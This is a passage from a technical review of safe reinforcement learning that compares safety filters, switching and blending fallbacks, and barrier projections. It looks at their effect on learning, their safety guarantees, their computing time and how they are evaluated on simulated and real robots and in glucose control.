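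Running each method at several settings and comparing returns at equal levels of safety would be more informative. Tomilin and colleagues did part of this by training a Lagrangian version of PPO with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than loosening it to 35 increased it, so results at 25 are a poor guide to results at a budget near zero. Cao and colleagues varied the margin at which the fallback takes full control. AutoSafe's quadrotor had no violations at the threshold used in their main comparison, 0.5, but averaged one per run at a threshold of 0.

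### Interventions and corrections

A falling intervention rate, which researchers often take as a sign that the policy is learning to be safe, can also mean that the policy has become too conservative to perform its task well. In the building task of Markgraf and colleagues, a filter in the environment intervened about 17 times per episode when there was no penalty for interventions. A penalty with a weight of 1 eliminated the interventions, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The best return in that task, −12.6, came from a policy that still triggered about 12 interventions per episode.

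The intervention rate is of little use when a method blends the policy's action with a fallback action. AutoSafe changes the action in almost every state, so Cao and colleagues track the intervention weight λ instead. They interpret its decline during training as a sign that the policy is learning safer behaviour and relying less on the fallback. However, λ also falls when the network learns a higher sharpness p, even though the machine is just as close to danger as before. Plotting the margin alongside λ would separate the two explanations.

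The size of the correction is a poor measure of danger. When the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, a cautious barrier function (α = 1) lowers a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to −0.5 m/s², a correction of 1.5 m/s², although the cart has half a metre to spare. At 0.7 m from the wall, a filter that only keeps the cart recoverable lowers the same proposal to 0.91 m/s². This correction is only 0.09 m/s², but without it a crash becomes certain.

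When a machine has several actuators, the size of a correction also depends on the units used for each action. A change of 1 newton in a force and a change of 1 radian in a steering angle contribute equally to a sum of squares. Designers usually rescale every action to run from −1 to 1, which removes the units but assumes that the full range of each actuator matters equally.

### Return and learning speed

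The highest return on a task may be impossible for any safe policy to achieve. In CRAX's hardest circling task, the circle that earns the most reward lies outside the permitted area. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO without a safety constraint stayed on that circle for an entire episode. Comparing a safe method's return with PPO's shows how much return is lost to the constraint, but the safe method should not be marked down for earning less.

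Many simulators end an episode at the first violation. This lowers the return if rewards are positive, because the policy misses all later rewards, but it could raise the return if rewards are negative, as in glucose control. Cao and colleagues use a glucose reward that avoids this problem by giving −1,000 for any level outside the limits.

Averages can conceal failed training runs. In their main comparison, Markgraf and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This keeps a few unusual runs from skewing a comparison between algorithms, but someone deploying one of the policies on a machine would want to know about the lowest quarter. They list ordinary means and standard deviations in an appendix. Their main charts also show each improved method only at its best penalty weight, which favours methods that need careful tuning.

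Comparisons of learning speed depend on when the experiment stops. Oh and colleagues stopped after 100,000 steps on the goal task, when CPO was still far behind the other methods. When they trained CPO for longer, it reached about the same return. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps, 5,000 times as long. A short budget is appropriate if each step adds wear to a real robot, while a long one makes more sense if the policy will train only in a simulator.

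Fast learning may also come with more violations. Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed by the area under the curve of return against training steps. Of the four methods they analysed, P3O, which raises a penalty when the cost exceeds the budget, learned fastest on average. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task but one.

Tuning a setting unrelated to safety can change how methods rank. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced the limit on how far PPO may change its policy in one update, the returns of three methods on a box-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had been ahead of them.

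### Computing time

Cao and colleagues measured how long each method took to choose an action. The table gives averages in milliseconds.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a safeguard | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Simplex (replacement) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Barrier program (projection) | 8.2 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| RL-AR (blending) | 3.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
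| AutoSafe (blending) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The barrier program is the slowest method because it solves an optimisation problem before every action. Every method is fast enough for the cart-pole and the quadrotor, which need a new action every 20 ms, but the quadruped needs one every 5 ms and the barrier program takes 8.9 ms. A simulator can pause until the action is ready, so the delay does not affect the method's score, but a real robot would keep moving in the meantime.

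Simplex's low average computation time of 0.3 ms on the quadrotor is partly a bad sign, because it suggests that the fallback was in control most of the time. Cao and colleagues explain that the neural network does not run while the fallback is in control, and that the fallback needs only a matrix multiplication.

Small differences in the table are probably not meaningful, since the figures come from one training run per method. For example, AutoSafe was slightly faster than SAC on the glucose task, even though it performs every calculation that SAC does and a few more. The figures are also averages, but a real controller has to meet its deadline at every step. The slowest case, which Nesti and colleagues reported for their pendulum, is therefore more useful for hardware.

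Markgraf and colleagues found that training took longer when they differentiated through the projection than when they treated the filter as part of the environment. It took about 3.6 times as long for the point robot, 6 times for the pendulum, and 12 times for the quadrotor and the building. For the point robot, the projection only has to move an action into a known safe set. In the other tasks, it has to ensure that every state the disturbances could lead to lies within the recoverable set, which is a larger problem.

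These ratios are partly due to the general-purpose software that Markgraf and colleagues used. A filter with a single constraint and a closed-form solution, like SAFTER, should avoid most of the extra time. The difference also disappears once training ends, because running the trained policy requires the projected action but not its derivatives.

### Conditions that few tests include

Most of these experiments give the controller accurate knowledge of the state, which is an optimistic assumption. In glucose control, for example, the simulation includes the delayed effect of insulin, which is often impossible to measure in a patient. Cao and colleagues' policy receives only the glucose level, its latest change and the time since the meal. But their fallback comes from a model whose state includes this insulin effect, so a real pump would have to estimate it.

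Learning from camera images is much harder. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the usual measurements with images, no method learned anything useful on five of their eight tasks. On the other three, every method earned less and found it harder to stay within the budget. A filter might help, but it would also have to estimate from the images how close the danger is.

Small sensor errors can matter a great deal at the edge of the recoverable set. Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and is exactly 0.5 m from the wall, the distance it needs to stop. If its speed sensor reads 5% low, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 0.45 m, which leaves an apparent margin of 5 cm. Yuan and colleagues' tools can produce this kind of error repeatedly, so that every method is tested with the same one.

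Tests with changed dynamics often stay within the range the safeguard is designed to handle. Markgraf and colleagues add random disturbances to the quadrotor and the point robot, but draw them from a bounded range, as robust safeguards assume. Their experiments test whether the method works as intended within that range, but not how quickly safety would deteriorate if a heavier payload or a worn motor pushed the machine outside it.

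Moving obstacles change the recoverable set. If the cart is 0.7 m from a stationary wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, it can stop in time. If the wall is also moving towards the cart at 0.5 m/s, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s. To escape, the cart would have to brake and then reverse at 0.5 m/s, but the gap would shrink by 1.125 m before it reached that speed, so a crash is unavoidable. A monitor that treats the wall as stationary would still report a positive margin.

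Cao and colleagues tested a cart-pole between two moving obstacles, after adapting the recoverable region to change as the obstacles move. They show an evaluation episode without a violation, which shows that the idea can work but doesn't give a failure rate. Their similar test with a quadrotor uses a stationary obstacle. Safety Gymnasium's moving obstacles, called gremlins, would allow a larger test, but Oh and colleagues did not include them.

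Researchers also often use too few training runs. They repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial network and the exploration noise. Cao and colleagues and Oh and colleagues used five seeds, and Markgraf and colleagues used seven. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method on their easiest level with 20 seeds to find out how many are enough. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then shrank slowly as more were added.

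Those figures are averages over the tasks, and the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 seeds because training occasionally failed altogether. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, and a researcher with only those three results could not have known they were unrepresentative.

Five seeds may be enough to compare average returns, but they are too few to rule out an occasional unsafe policy. If one training run in ten produces such a policy, five runs will miss it 59% of the time. A researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Faster simulators make that practical. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO for 500 million steps on a simulated robot arm in 13 minutes, so 29 runs would take a little over six hours.

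## Whether overriding actions harms learning

Critics of outside filters expect abrupt overrides to make learning slower and less reliable. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter leaves the best safe policy available, but not that training will find it, so their theorem does not settle whether overrides harm learning. The experiments seem to contradict each other, but they often make different comparisons. For example, a learner with a filter can do better than one without a filter but worse than one whose filter intervenes more gently.

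### Overriding compared with no filter

Cao and colleagues trained eight methods on four simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The methods were AutoSafe, plain SAC, a Simplex switch, a barrier program that projects actions, RL-AR, residual learning, a Lagrangian method, and a reward penalty based on the system's distance from a safe operating point.

The table gives average returns and the standard deviations across runs. The figures for the fallback alone come from runs with a takeover threshold so high that the fallback was always in control. Two sets of such runs gave different averages on the glucose and quadrotor tasks.

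| Task | Fallback alone | Plain SAC | Switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 304.3 | 478.6 ± 2.4 | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 477.7 ± 2.5 |
| Glucose | −141.5 and −129.7 | −155.0 ± 12.4 | −124.0 ± 4.1 | −131.2 ± 3.7 |
| Quadrotor | 9.9 and 11.2 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 740.8 ± 27.2 |
| Quadruped | 1,416.6 | 601.5 ± 330.5 | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 |

Switching had a higher return than plain SAC on three of the four tasks, and about three times as high on the quadruped. It also had far fewer violations, with none on the cart-pole and glucose tasks, 50 per run instead of 2,437 on the quadrotor, and 0.2 instead of 1,896 on the quadruped. Overriding lowered the return only on the cart-pole, where the large standard deviation suggests that some runs learned well and others did not.

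However, neither plain SAC nor switching learned the quadrotor task. The reward is at most 1 per step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A drone that hovered at its starting point, 1.7 m from the target, would earn about 50.

Oh and colleagues also found that overriding actions did not harm learning. They trained SAC on the goal and circle tasks described earlier, with and without their filters. On the goal task, filtered and unfiltered policies reached about the same return. On the circle task, SAC with the rollout-based filter learned faster than plain SAC, reached a clearly higher return, and had no violations. This task's reward encourages speed near a wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes much of its exploration on collisions. The value-based filter, which let some unsafe actions through, gave about the same final return as plain SAC.

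Part of this benefit may come from how the experiment handled collisions. Plain SAC's episodes ended at the first violation, while the filtered learner carried on. An unfiltered learner that could continue after hitting a wall might have narrowed the gap.

Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig studied the same question in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025). Oh and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a filter can speed up learning by preventing unsafe exploration. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the paper's experiments on a real quadrotor also confirmed the advantage of penalties proportional to the size of each correction. FAITH's ablation also supports training with the filter on, because a policy trained without the filter did worse when the filter was applied than one trained with it.

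A filter does not always speed up learning. Cinun and Hu trained the simulated Go2 robot using SAC with and without filters on the same maps, and counted the steps before its success rate in training first reached 90%, averaged over five runs. Plain SAC needed 5.9 million steps. SAFTER, which simulates braking before it corrects a command, needed 4.06 million, 30.6% fewer. Two barrier filters that considered only the present distances to obstacles needed about 6.2 million, slightly more than plain SAC.

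The simulated braking probably made the difference. A version that enforced the same braking condition with a numerical solver needed 4.13 million steps, almost the same as SAFTER. A filter that ignores braking can let the robot enter a state from which a crash is unavoidable, and the crash ends the training episode.

SAFTER's policy had also learned to perform better without its filter. On maps like those used in training, it succeeded in 95.1% of runs with the filter off and 99.7% with it on. For one of the filters that used only current distances, the success rates were 76.6% with the filter off and 90.1% with it on.

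### Switching compared with blending

The main evidence against abrupt overrides comes from the quadrotor, where AutoSafe earned a return of 740.8 and switching earned 17.5. A difference in which actions the two methods allow cannot explain this gap. Both gave the fallback full control at the same margin, 0.5. Above that margin, the switch let the policy execute any action, including the blend that AutoSafe would have executed. A policy trained with the switch could therefore, in principle, have copied AutoSafe's flight and earned the same return, but it did not learn to do so.

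One of the five runs probably came close. With the threshold at 0, switching had a mean return of 142.9 on the quadrotor, with a standard deviation of 297.0. Returns on this task cannot be negative, so one run must have done far better than the others. For example, one run could have returned about 674 and the other four about 10, which is roughly the fallback's return on its own. Switching may therefore make learning unreliable rather than impossible.

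One reason may be that the learner saw the results of very few of its own decisions on the quadrotor. The switch's computing time there was about a ninth of plain SAC's, so the network can have chosen at most about one action in nine.

On the glucose task, switching did slightly better than AutoSafe, but this provides little evidence about learning because the fallback alone did nearly as well as either method. The fallback's two averages also differ by 11.8, even though it was in full control both times. That difference is larger than the 7.2 between switching and AutoSafe.

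The quadruped result depends on the threshold. The main comparison used 0.5 on the quadrotor and the quadruped, although the appendix gives 0 as the default. Of the values that Cao and colleagues tested, 0.5 was the lowest at which AutoSafe had no violations on either task. The quadruped's returns at four thresholds were as follows:

| Threshold | AutoSafe | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,484.7 ± 985.7 | 1,558.6 ± 690.0 |
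| 0.25 | 2,549.6 ± 971.9 | 2,072.8 ± 758.0 |
| 0.5 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 |
| 0.75 | 1,479.2 ± 76.9 | 1,969.6 ± 427.4 |

With a margin threshold of 0.5, the difference between AutoSafe and switching is much smaller than the variation between runs. With a threshold of 0, AutoSafe earned more than twice as much as switching, with about one violation per run. With a threshold of 0.75, neither method had any violations and switching earned more. At that threshold, AutoSafe had to move fully to the fallback as the margin fell from 1 to 0.75, so the fallback had a large share of control almost everywhere, whereas switching left the policy free until the margin reached 0.75.

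Cao and colleagues isolated one possible cause in a smaller experiment. They compared switching and blending on the cart-pole with the goal 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the fallback's target. The learned policy and the fallback worked against each other more as the distance grew.

The critic's loss measures how far its estimates are from their training targets. Under switching, this loss rose as the conflict grew. Interventions became less frequent at first, but with the goal at 0.1 or 0.2 m, they stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, around when the critic's loss rose sharply. AutoSafe performed well with all three goals, and its intervention weight kept falling.

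This is the best evidence that overriding can harm learning, because only the goal and the intervention method changed, but it does not establish how. A poor critic could keep the policy proposing unsafe actions, or frequent interventions could make the critic poor, and the two probably reinforce each other. A higher sharpness p could also partly explain AutoSafe's falling weight.

Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe three times on a real cart-pole. Its return rose while its intervention weight fell, but they did not run the switch on the same hardware.

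### The barrier baseline

The barrier program did badly in the main experiment. On the quadrotor, it earned 132.4 with 877 violations per run. On the quadruped, it earned only 12.9 with 17,502 violations, about nine times as many as plain SAC. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of both switching and projection on these tasks to frequent, abrupt interventions. For projection, the formula in their appendix suggests a simpler explanation.

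The program used the distance to each limit as its barrier function, with a constant of 0.5. For the cart moving towards a wall, the barrier condition is then

−v ≥ −0.5d

The condition does not contain the acceleration, which is the problem of relative degree again. At v = 1 m/s and d = 1 m, the condition requires −1 to be at least −0.5, which is false whatever the motor does. The program therefore has no solution, although the cart needs only half a metre to stop. At v = 0.4 m/s and d = 1 m, the condition holds whatever the motor does, so the program allows even full acceleration.

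The same problem affects the limits listed for all four tasks. In the cart-pole task, the limit is 0.5 m from the centre, so a cart that passes the centre at more than 0.25 m/s already breaks the condition. The quadruped's policy controls accelerations, but the quadruped's limits are on height. In the glucose model, insulin enters the blood, then builds up a delayed effect, then changes the glucose level, so the dose appears only in the third derivative of glucose.

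Cao and colleagues report that the program often had no solution near the boundary and suggest that more tuning might help, but no value of the constant would make the condition depend on the action. The program still had fewer violations than plain SAC on three tasks. With this formula, the difference could have come only from how the program handled unsolvable cases or from details that the appendix omits.

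A valid barrier function was already available. The Simplex monitor's margin, 1 − sᵀPs, never shrinks under the fallback in the linear model, so the fallback's action always satisfies the barrier condition inside the ellipsoid. The margin's first derivative also contains the action. For the cart between two walls, this margin was 1 − x² − 2v². At x = 0.6 m, with the cart moving outwards at 0.4 m/s and α = 1, the condition becomes

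a ≤ −0.1

A projection would change full acceleration to braking at 0.1 m/s², while the fallback would brake at 0.7 m/s². Running this projection on the four tasks would have compared projection, switching and blending fairly, since all three would have used the same ellipsoid.

The published result therefore provides little evidence about well-built barriers. The Go2 experiments are more informative, because whether the filter sped up or slowed learning in them depended on the choice of barrier.

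### Learning through the correction

A projection inside the policy raises a separate concern, because its gradient loses the direction that points across the safety boundary. Markgraf and colleagues measured the effect on four tasks with two learning algorithms, TD3 and A2C, using seven training runs per method. TD3 resembles SAC but outputs a single action instead of a distribution. A2C's updates are the same whether the projection is in the policy or in the environment.

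Each algorithm was tuned without a filter, and those settings were then kept. The table gives average returns, and its last column shows A2C without any remedy.

| Task | TD3, projection in environment | TD3, projection in policy | TD3, projection in policy with best remedy | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −7.5 | −177.1 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −44.3 | −66.1 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −19.5 |
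| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −12.6 | −14.1 |

On three tasks, moving the plain projection into the TD3 policy made the return much worse, and several runs never converged. On the quadrotor, the filter still corrected about 200 actions per test episode, apparently at every step, so the policy had not learned to propose safe actions. With the projection in the environment, the filter made almost as many corrections, 194 per episode.

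The remedies solved most of the problem. The penalty critic worked best on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, and the per-sample loss worked best on the point robot. In statistical tests on all four tasks, projection in the policy with a suitable remedy matched or beat projection in the environment with its own reward penalty. That reward penalty raised the quadrotor's return to −42.8 but lowered the return on the pendulum and the building at every weight tested.

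The remedies affected A2C differently from TD3. A2C failed on the pendulum without a remedy, but the per-sample loss raised its return to between −7 and −8. On the point robot, A2C without a remedy did better than any version of TD3, and every remedy made it worse. The choice of learning algorithm could therefore matter more than the position of the filter. The experiments include no unfiltered learner, so they do not show whether filtering itself harmed learning.

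Cinun and Hu found that the same kind of gradient helped. They compared SAFTER's exact Jacobian with the identity matrix, which makes the training algorithm act as if the filter would leave the proposed action unchanged. The filter worked the same way in both cases, and they tried each version with and without a reward term that discourages corrections.

They then tested the robots on three unfamiliar maps. The easiest had more obstacles than the training maps, the next had narrower passages, and the hardest had obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. The table gives success rates.

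| Gradient through the filter | Reward discourages corrections | Easiest map | Middle map | Hardest map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Identity | Yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | No | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| Identity | No | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

A robot approaching a wall illustrates the likely reason. Suppose the filter limits the robot's forward speed, and the critic estimates that going faster would raise the return. The exact Jacobian removes this signal, because a higher proposal would not make the robot go any faster. The identity matrix keeps it, so the policy proposes a higher speed, the filter cuts it back to the same limit, and the next update raises the proposal again. On a new map, where the filter limits speed in different places, the robot may execute some of these exaggerated commands.

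Removing the reward term that discouraged large corrections lowered the identity version's success rate on the middle map from 41.6% to 9.0%, which supports this explanation. However, the exact version did better on the two harder maps without the term, so discouraging corrections does not always help.

The missing gradient direction therefore prevents runaway proposals when the best action lies on the boundary of the safe set, but it can leave a policy stuck outside the set when the best action lies further inside. SAC is probably less likely to get stuck than TD3 because of its exploration noise. If only accelerations of −0.5 m/s² or below are safe, a SAC policy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² still draws a safe action about 16% of the time, and that action gives a complete gradient. TD3 updates its policy using only the single action it outputs, so the direction is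 missing whenever that action is unsafe. SAC's noise does not help much when the mean is far outside the safe set.

The Go2 filter also removed only one of the gradient's three directions. In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, several constraints can be active at once, which may remove every direction of the gradient.

### Why the results differ

A restrictive filter lowers the return that a policy can reach. AutoSafe's return on the quadruped fell by more than half as the switch's threshold rose from 0 to 0.75. But restrictiveness does not explain why a policy fails to learn behavior that the filter permits. On the cart-pole, raising the threshold over the same range increased the average return from 384.5 to 430.5 and cut the standard deviation from 127.9 to 2.4. SAFTER also learned fastest on the Go2, even though it was more cautious than the filters that ignored braking. Its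 successful runs on the easiest unfamiliar map took about 31 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 for those filters.

Whether overriding actions harms learning may depend more on what the monitor checks than on how cautious it is. The Simplex monitor checks only the state, so once the margin reaches the threshold, the switch replaces every action the policy proposes, even one that brakes harder than the fallback. The filters of Oh and colleagues also check the proposed action, so a policy near danger can keep control by proposing something safe, and it can learn from the result.

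The results on the four AutoSafe tasks fit well with the idea that overriding does more harm when the fallback conflicts with the task. On glucose, the reward is highest at about 139 mg/dL and the fallback steers towards 138, so an override sacrifices almost no reward. On the quadruped, cart-pole and quadrotor, the fallback alone earned about 70%, 64% and 1% of AutoSafe's return, and switching fell behind AutoSafe by 7%, 20% and 98% respectively. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the quadrotor is also difficult in other ways, but the cart-pole experiment, which changed only the conflict, points in the same direction.

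Conflict between the policy and the fallback makes overrides more frequent, because the policy keeps returning to the place the fallback moves it away from. How much each override harms learning may depend on which action the critic learns from. When the filter is part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, the critic's estimates may be flat across actions in an overridden state, but they are based on experience.

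A critic that learns only from executed actions can also go wrong if its training targets use actions that the filter would have replaced. Suppose that in some state the fallback always brakes at 0.8 m/s², and the critic correctly values that action at 10. The critic has no data on full acceleration in that state and guesses a value of 14. If the policy proposes full acceleration, an algorithm that doesn't apply the filter when it calculates the training target for the previous step will use 0.99 × 14 instead of 0.99 × 10, making the target almost 4 too high. Since the fallback always replaces the proposal, no new experience corrects the guess, and the error can spread to earlier states.

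Cinun and Hu avoid this by filtering the next action before calculating the target, and Markgraf and colleagues do the same for projections inside the policy. Cao and colleagues blame the switch's failure on extrapolation errors in the critic, which this mistake would produce. Their analysis assumes a critic that scores executed actions, but they do not say how the switching baseline calculates its targets. If it leaves the next action unfiltered, adding the filter would be a small change to the training code and might remove much of the harm without any blending.

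The type of learner explains the differences between TD3 and A2C, but not the main disagreement. Both Cao and colleagues and Oh and colleagues used SAC and replaced unsafe actions with actions from a fallback. Their results probably differ because of the monitor, the amount of conflict and the critic's training data, but the published experiments change all three at once.

AutoSafe gives the fallback some weight in almost every state, which steadies the drone while the policy is still poor. This could explain much of its success on the quadrotor, where plain SAC also failed, even if the smoother gradient contributed little. But blending alone is not enough, since RL-AR blends too and averaged only 88.8 on that task, with about 47,000 violations per run.

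### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the machine, the fallback, the ellipsoid and the learner the same and change one part at a time. Cao and colleagues' cart-pole would be a good starting point, with the goal either at the fallback's target or 0.2 m away. Each comparison below would isolate one explanation.

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
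|---|---|
| Goal at the fallback's target, or 0.2 m away | Conflict between fallback and task |
| Switch that checks only the state, or one that also checks the proposed action | Unnecessary overrides |
| Switch whose critic scores proposals, or executed actions with filtered or unfiltered targets | Errors in the critic |
| Blend with the gradient passing through it, or the same blend inside the environment | The value of the smoother gradient |

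If the switch performed as well as the blend once its critic used the correct targets, the training code would be the problem rather than abrupt intervention. If the blend learned equally well when treated as part of the environment, its steadying effect would matter more than its gradient. The experiment should also include a projection based on 1 − sᵀPs and an unfiltered learner that continues after a violation.

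This makes eight versions: four switches, two blends, the projection and the unfiltered learner. With 20 runs of each version on each of two goals, the experiment would need 320 runs. AutoSafe takes about 7.4 ms per step to choose an action and update its networks on the cart-pole, so a run of 200,000 steps takes about 25 minutes, not counting the simulation. All 320 runs would take under six days on one computer.

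The cart-pole has only one action, so an active projection removes the entire gradient. To find out how much losing only part of the gradient matters, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the quadrotor, where each run would take about two hours. Repeating it with TD3 and A2C would show which conclusions depend on SAC.

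## Whether gradual intervention keeps the safety guarantee

Blending may make learning easier, but it could also weaken the safety guarantee that the fallback was added to provide. The Simplex proof shows that the fallback, acting alone, keeps the machine inside an ellipsoid of recoverable states. In a blend, the fallback acts alone only when its weight λ is 1. At a λ of 0.6, the machine executes a mix of the two controllers' actions, which the proof does not cover.

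### A proof for continuous control

A separate proof does cover blends, and it comes from work with human pilots. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, kept remotely piloted drones inside a virtual fence at speeds above 100 km/h, using a microcontroller that weighed 10 grams. Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre in which the drone stops and hovers. The safety margin h is the lowest margin in that simulation, and the backup's weight is

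λ = e^(−βh)

where the constant β determines how late the backup takes over. AutoSafe's formula for λ gives practically the same values when its sharpness p is high, with p in the place of β.

The proof relies only on what happens at the boundary of the recoverable set. The drone moves continuously, so it must reach the boundary before leaving the set. At the boundary, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the drone does what the backup would do, and the backup never leaves the set. The proof therefore holds whatever the pilot commands inside the set, and it needs no assumption about the average of two actions.

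The safety guarantee assumes that the controller corrects its action at every instant, that the action never jumps when the state changes slightly, and that the model is exact. AutoSafe satisfies the condition at the boundary, but it chooses a new action only 50 times a second on the cart-pole. Its exploration noise makes the action jump during training, and its ellipsoid comes from a linear model of a nonlinear system.

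The same kind of filter has flown on a fighter jet. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blended a pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre on a modified F-16 to enforce a geofence and limits on g-force and altitude. They tested the filter in fourteen scenarios over five flights, and in some of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. They conclude that the filter enforced the limits in every test. This is impressive evidence that blending can work on a fast and complicated machine, but fourteen successes out of fourteen would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 19%.

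### AutoSafe's error bound

When λ is between 0 and 1, AutoSafe's derivation relies on its straight-line assumption. Cao and colleagues show that if the true margin is always within ε of a linear approximation, the margin of the blended action differs from the straight-line prediction by at most 2ε. The error at the blended action contributes up to ε, and the errors at the two ends of the line together contribute up to another ε.

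To allow for this error, λ has to satisfy

(1 − λ)(μ − qσ) + λm ≥ 2(1 + q)ε

As before, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margin under the policy's proposals, m is the margin of the safe action, and q is 1.645 for a 5% tolerance. With m = 0.5, the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.5 when the policy needs intervention, so the formula cannot certify any weight if ε is above about 0.095, even though the fallback's action is assumed to be safe.

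The bound is sound, but Cao and colleagues do not estimate ε for their tasks, and AutoSafe uses a simpler formula for λ than the one they derived. The bound covers only a single decision. If each of 100 decisions independently had a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be 99.4%. The bound also doesn't account for how far the machine moves before the controller can decide again.

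### One step across the boundary

The cart example shows why the time between decisions matters. The numbers below are a worked example using AutoSafe's formula, not experimental results.

The cart is 0.51 m from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, so it needs 0.5 m to stop. To get a margin between 0 and 1, take the share of the remaining distance that the cart does not need for stopping:

Δ = 1 − v²/(2d) ≈ 0.02

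The policy proposes full acceleration, the fallback brakes fully, and the controller chooses a new action every 0.02 s. The table shows the cart's position after one step under four rules.

| Rule | λ | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend with p = 25 | 0.613 | −0.225 | 0.4900 | 0.4955 |
| Blend with p = 1 | 0.969 | −0.939 | 0.4902 | 0.4814 |
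| State-only switch, no buffer | 0 | 1 | 0.4898 | 0.5202 |
| Blend or switch with a buffer of 0.05 | 1 | −1 | 0.4902 | 0.4802 |

With p = 25, the highest sharpness that AutoSafe allows, the cart brakes at only 0.225 m/s² and can no longer stop in time. The fallback takes full control at the next step, but the cart still hits the wall at about 0.1 m/s. A λ of 0.75 would have been enough to keep the cart recoverable.

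The switch does even worse, because it lets the policy accelerate the cart until the margin reaches zero. The cart then hits the wall at about 0.25 m/s. The weakness therefore affects any rule, blended or not, that uses only the present state and gives the fallback full control only at the boundary.

A shorter time step helps. With p = 25 and a step of 0.01 s, the cart would have about 2 mm to spare after the step. Lowering p to 1 also keeps the cart recoverable here, but when the cart has slowed to about 0.1 m/s, this blend also takes it over the boundary, though by far less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

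It is more practical to give the fallback full control before the margin reaches zero. With a buffer of 0.05, the cart in the example would already be braking fully. At 1 m/s, the cart also could not move from above the buffer to below zero in one step under the blend. The buffer has to suit the machine's speed, time step and the errors in its model.

### How much buffer AutoSafe needed

The takeover thresholds that Cao and colleagues tested act as buffers of this kind. Neither AutoSafe nor the Simplex switch had any violations on the cart-pole or glucose tasks, even without a buffer. On the other two tasks, the average number of violations per training run, with its standard deviation over five runs, was as follows:

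| Threshold | Quadrotor: AutoSafe | Quadrotor: switching | Quadruped: AutoSafe | Quadruped: switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 ± 1.2 | 53.6 ± 61.1 | 1.0 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 30.4 ± 48.5 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0 ± 53.7 | 0 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ellipsoid lies inside the safety limits, so a violation with no buffer means the machine left the ellipsoid and then crossed a limit before the fallback could bring it back. The guarantee is supposed to prevent this. The time step, the linear model or both could be responsible, and the experiment does not separate them.

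AutoSafe's violations were nevertheless rare. An average of 1.0 per run on the quadrotor means five violations in five million training steps. But the zeros in the main comparison depend on a large buffer. If violations occur independently, zero in five runs is also compatible with a true average of up to about 0.6 per run. Cao and colleagues could have strengthened the result by choosing the threshold on one set of runs and counting violations on another.

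The quadrotor results are good evidence that gradual intervention can improve safety in practice. At a threshold of 0.5, switching averaged 50 violations and AutoSafe had none. The blend probably slowed the drone before the fallback took over, while the switch left it at full speed until then. AutoSafe's average return on this task also rose, from 498.0 at a threshold of 0 to 740.8 at 0.5.

With a large enough buffer, however, switching was as safe as blending. At 0.75, neither method had a violation on any task, and switching earned the higher return on the quadruped. An engineer who can use a buffer that large may not need blending for safety.

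### The real cart-pole and moving obstacles

In the three training runs on a real cart-pole, the policy controlled the machine at 50 Hz from a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. A separate workstation updated the network and periodically sent new parameters to the Pi. Cao and colleagues describe the interaction as safe.

The experiment shows that a cheap computer can run the blend fast enough and that the method tolerates at least one real machine's friction, delays and sensor errors. It cannot establish a low failure rate, because three runs without a violation would be compatible with violations in as many as 63% of runs. Each run contains thousands of decisions, but these are far from independent tests because they all come from the same machine and from closely related policies.

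In the simulated test with two moving obstacles, the cart-pole's target also moved. Cao and colleagues used a formula to adapt the recoverable region, which avoided solving a new optimisation problem at every step. For the quadrotor, they represented the stationary obstacle with flat boundaries, which they updated as the drone moved around it.

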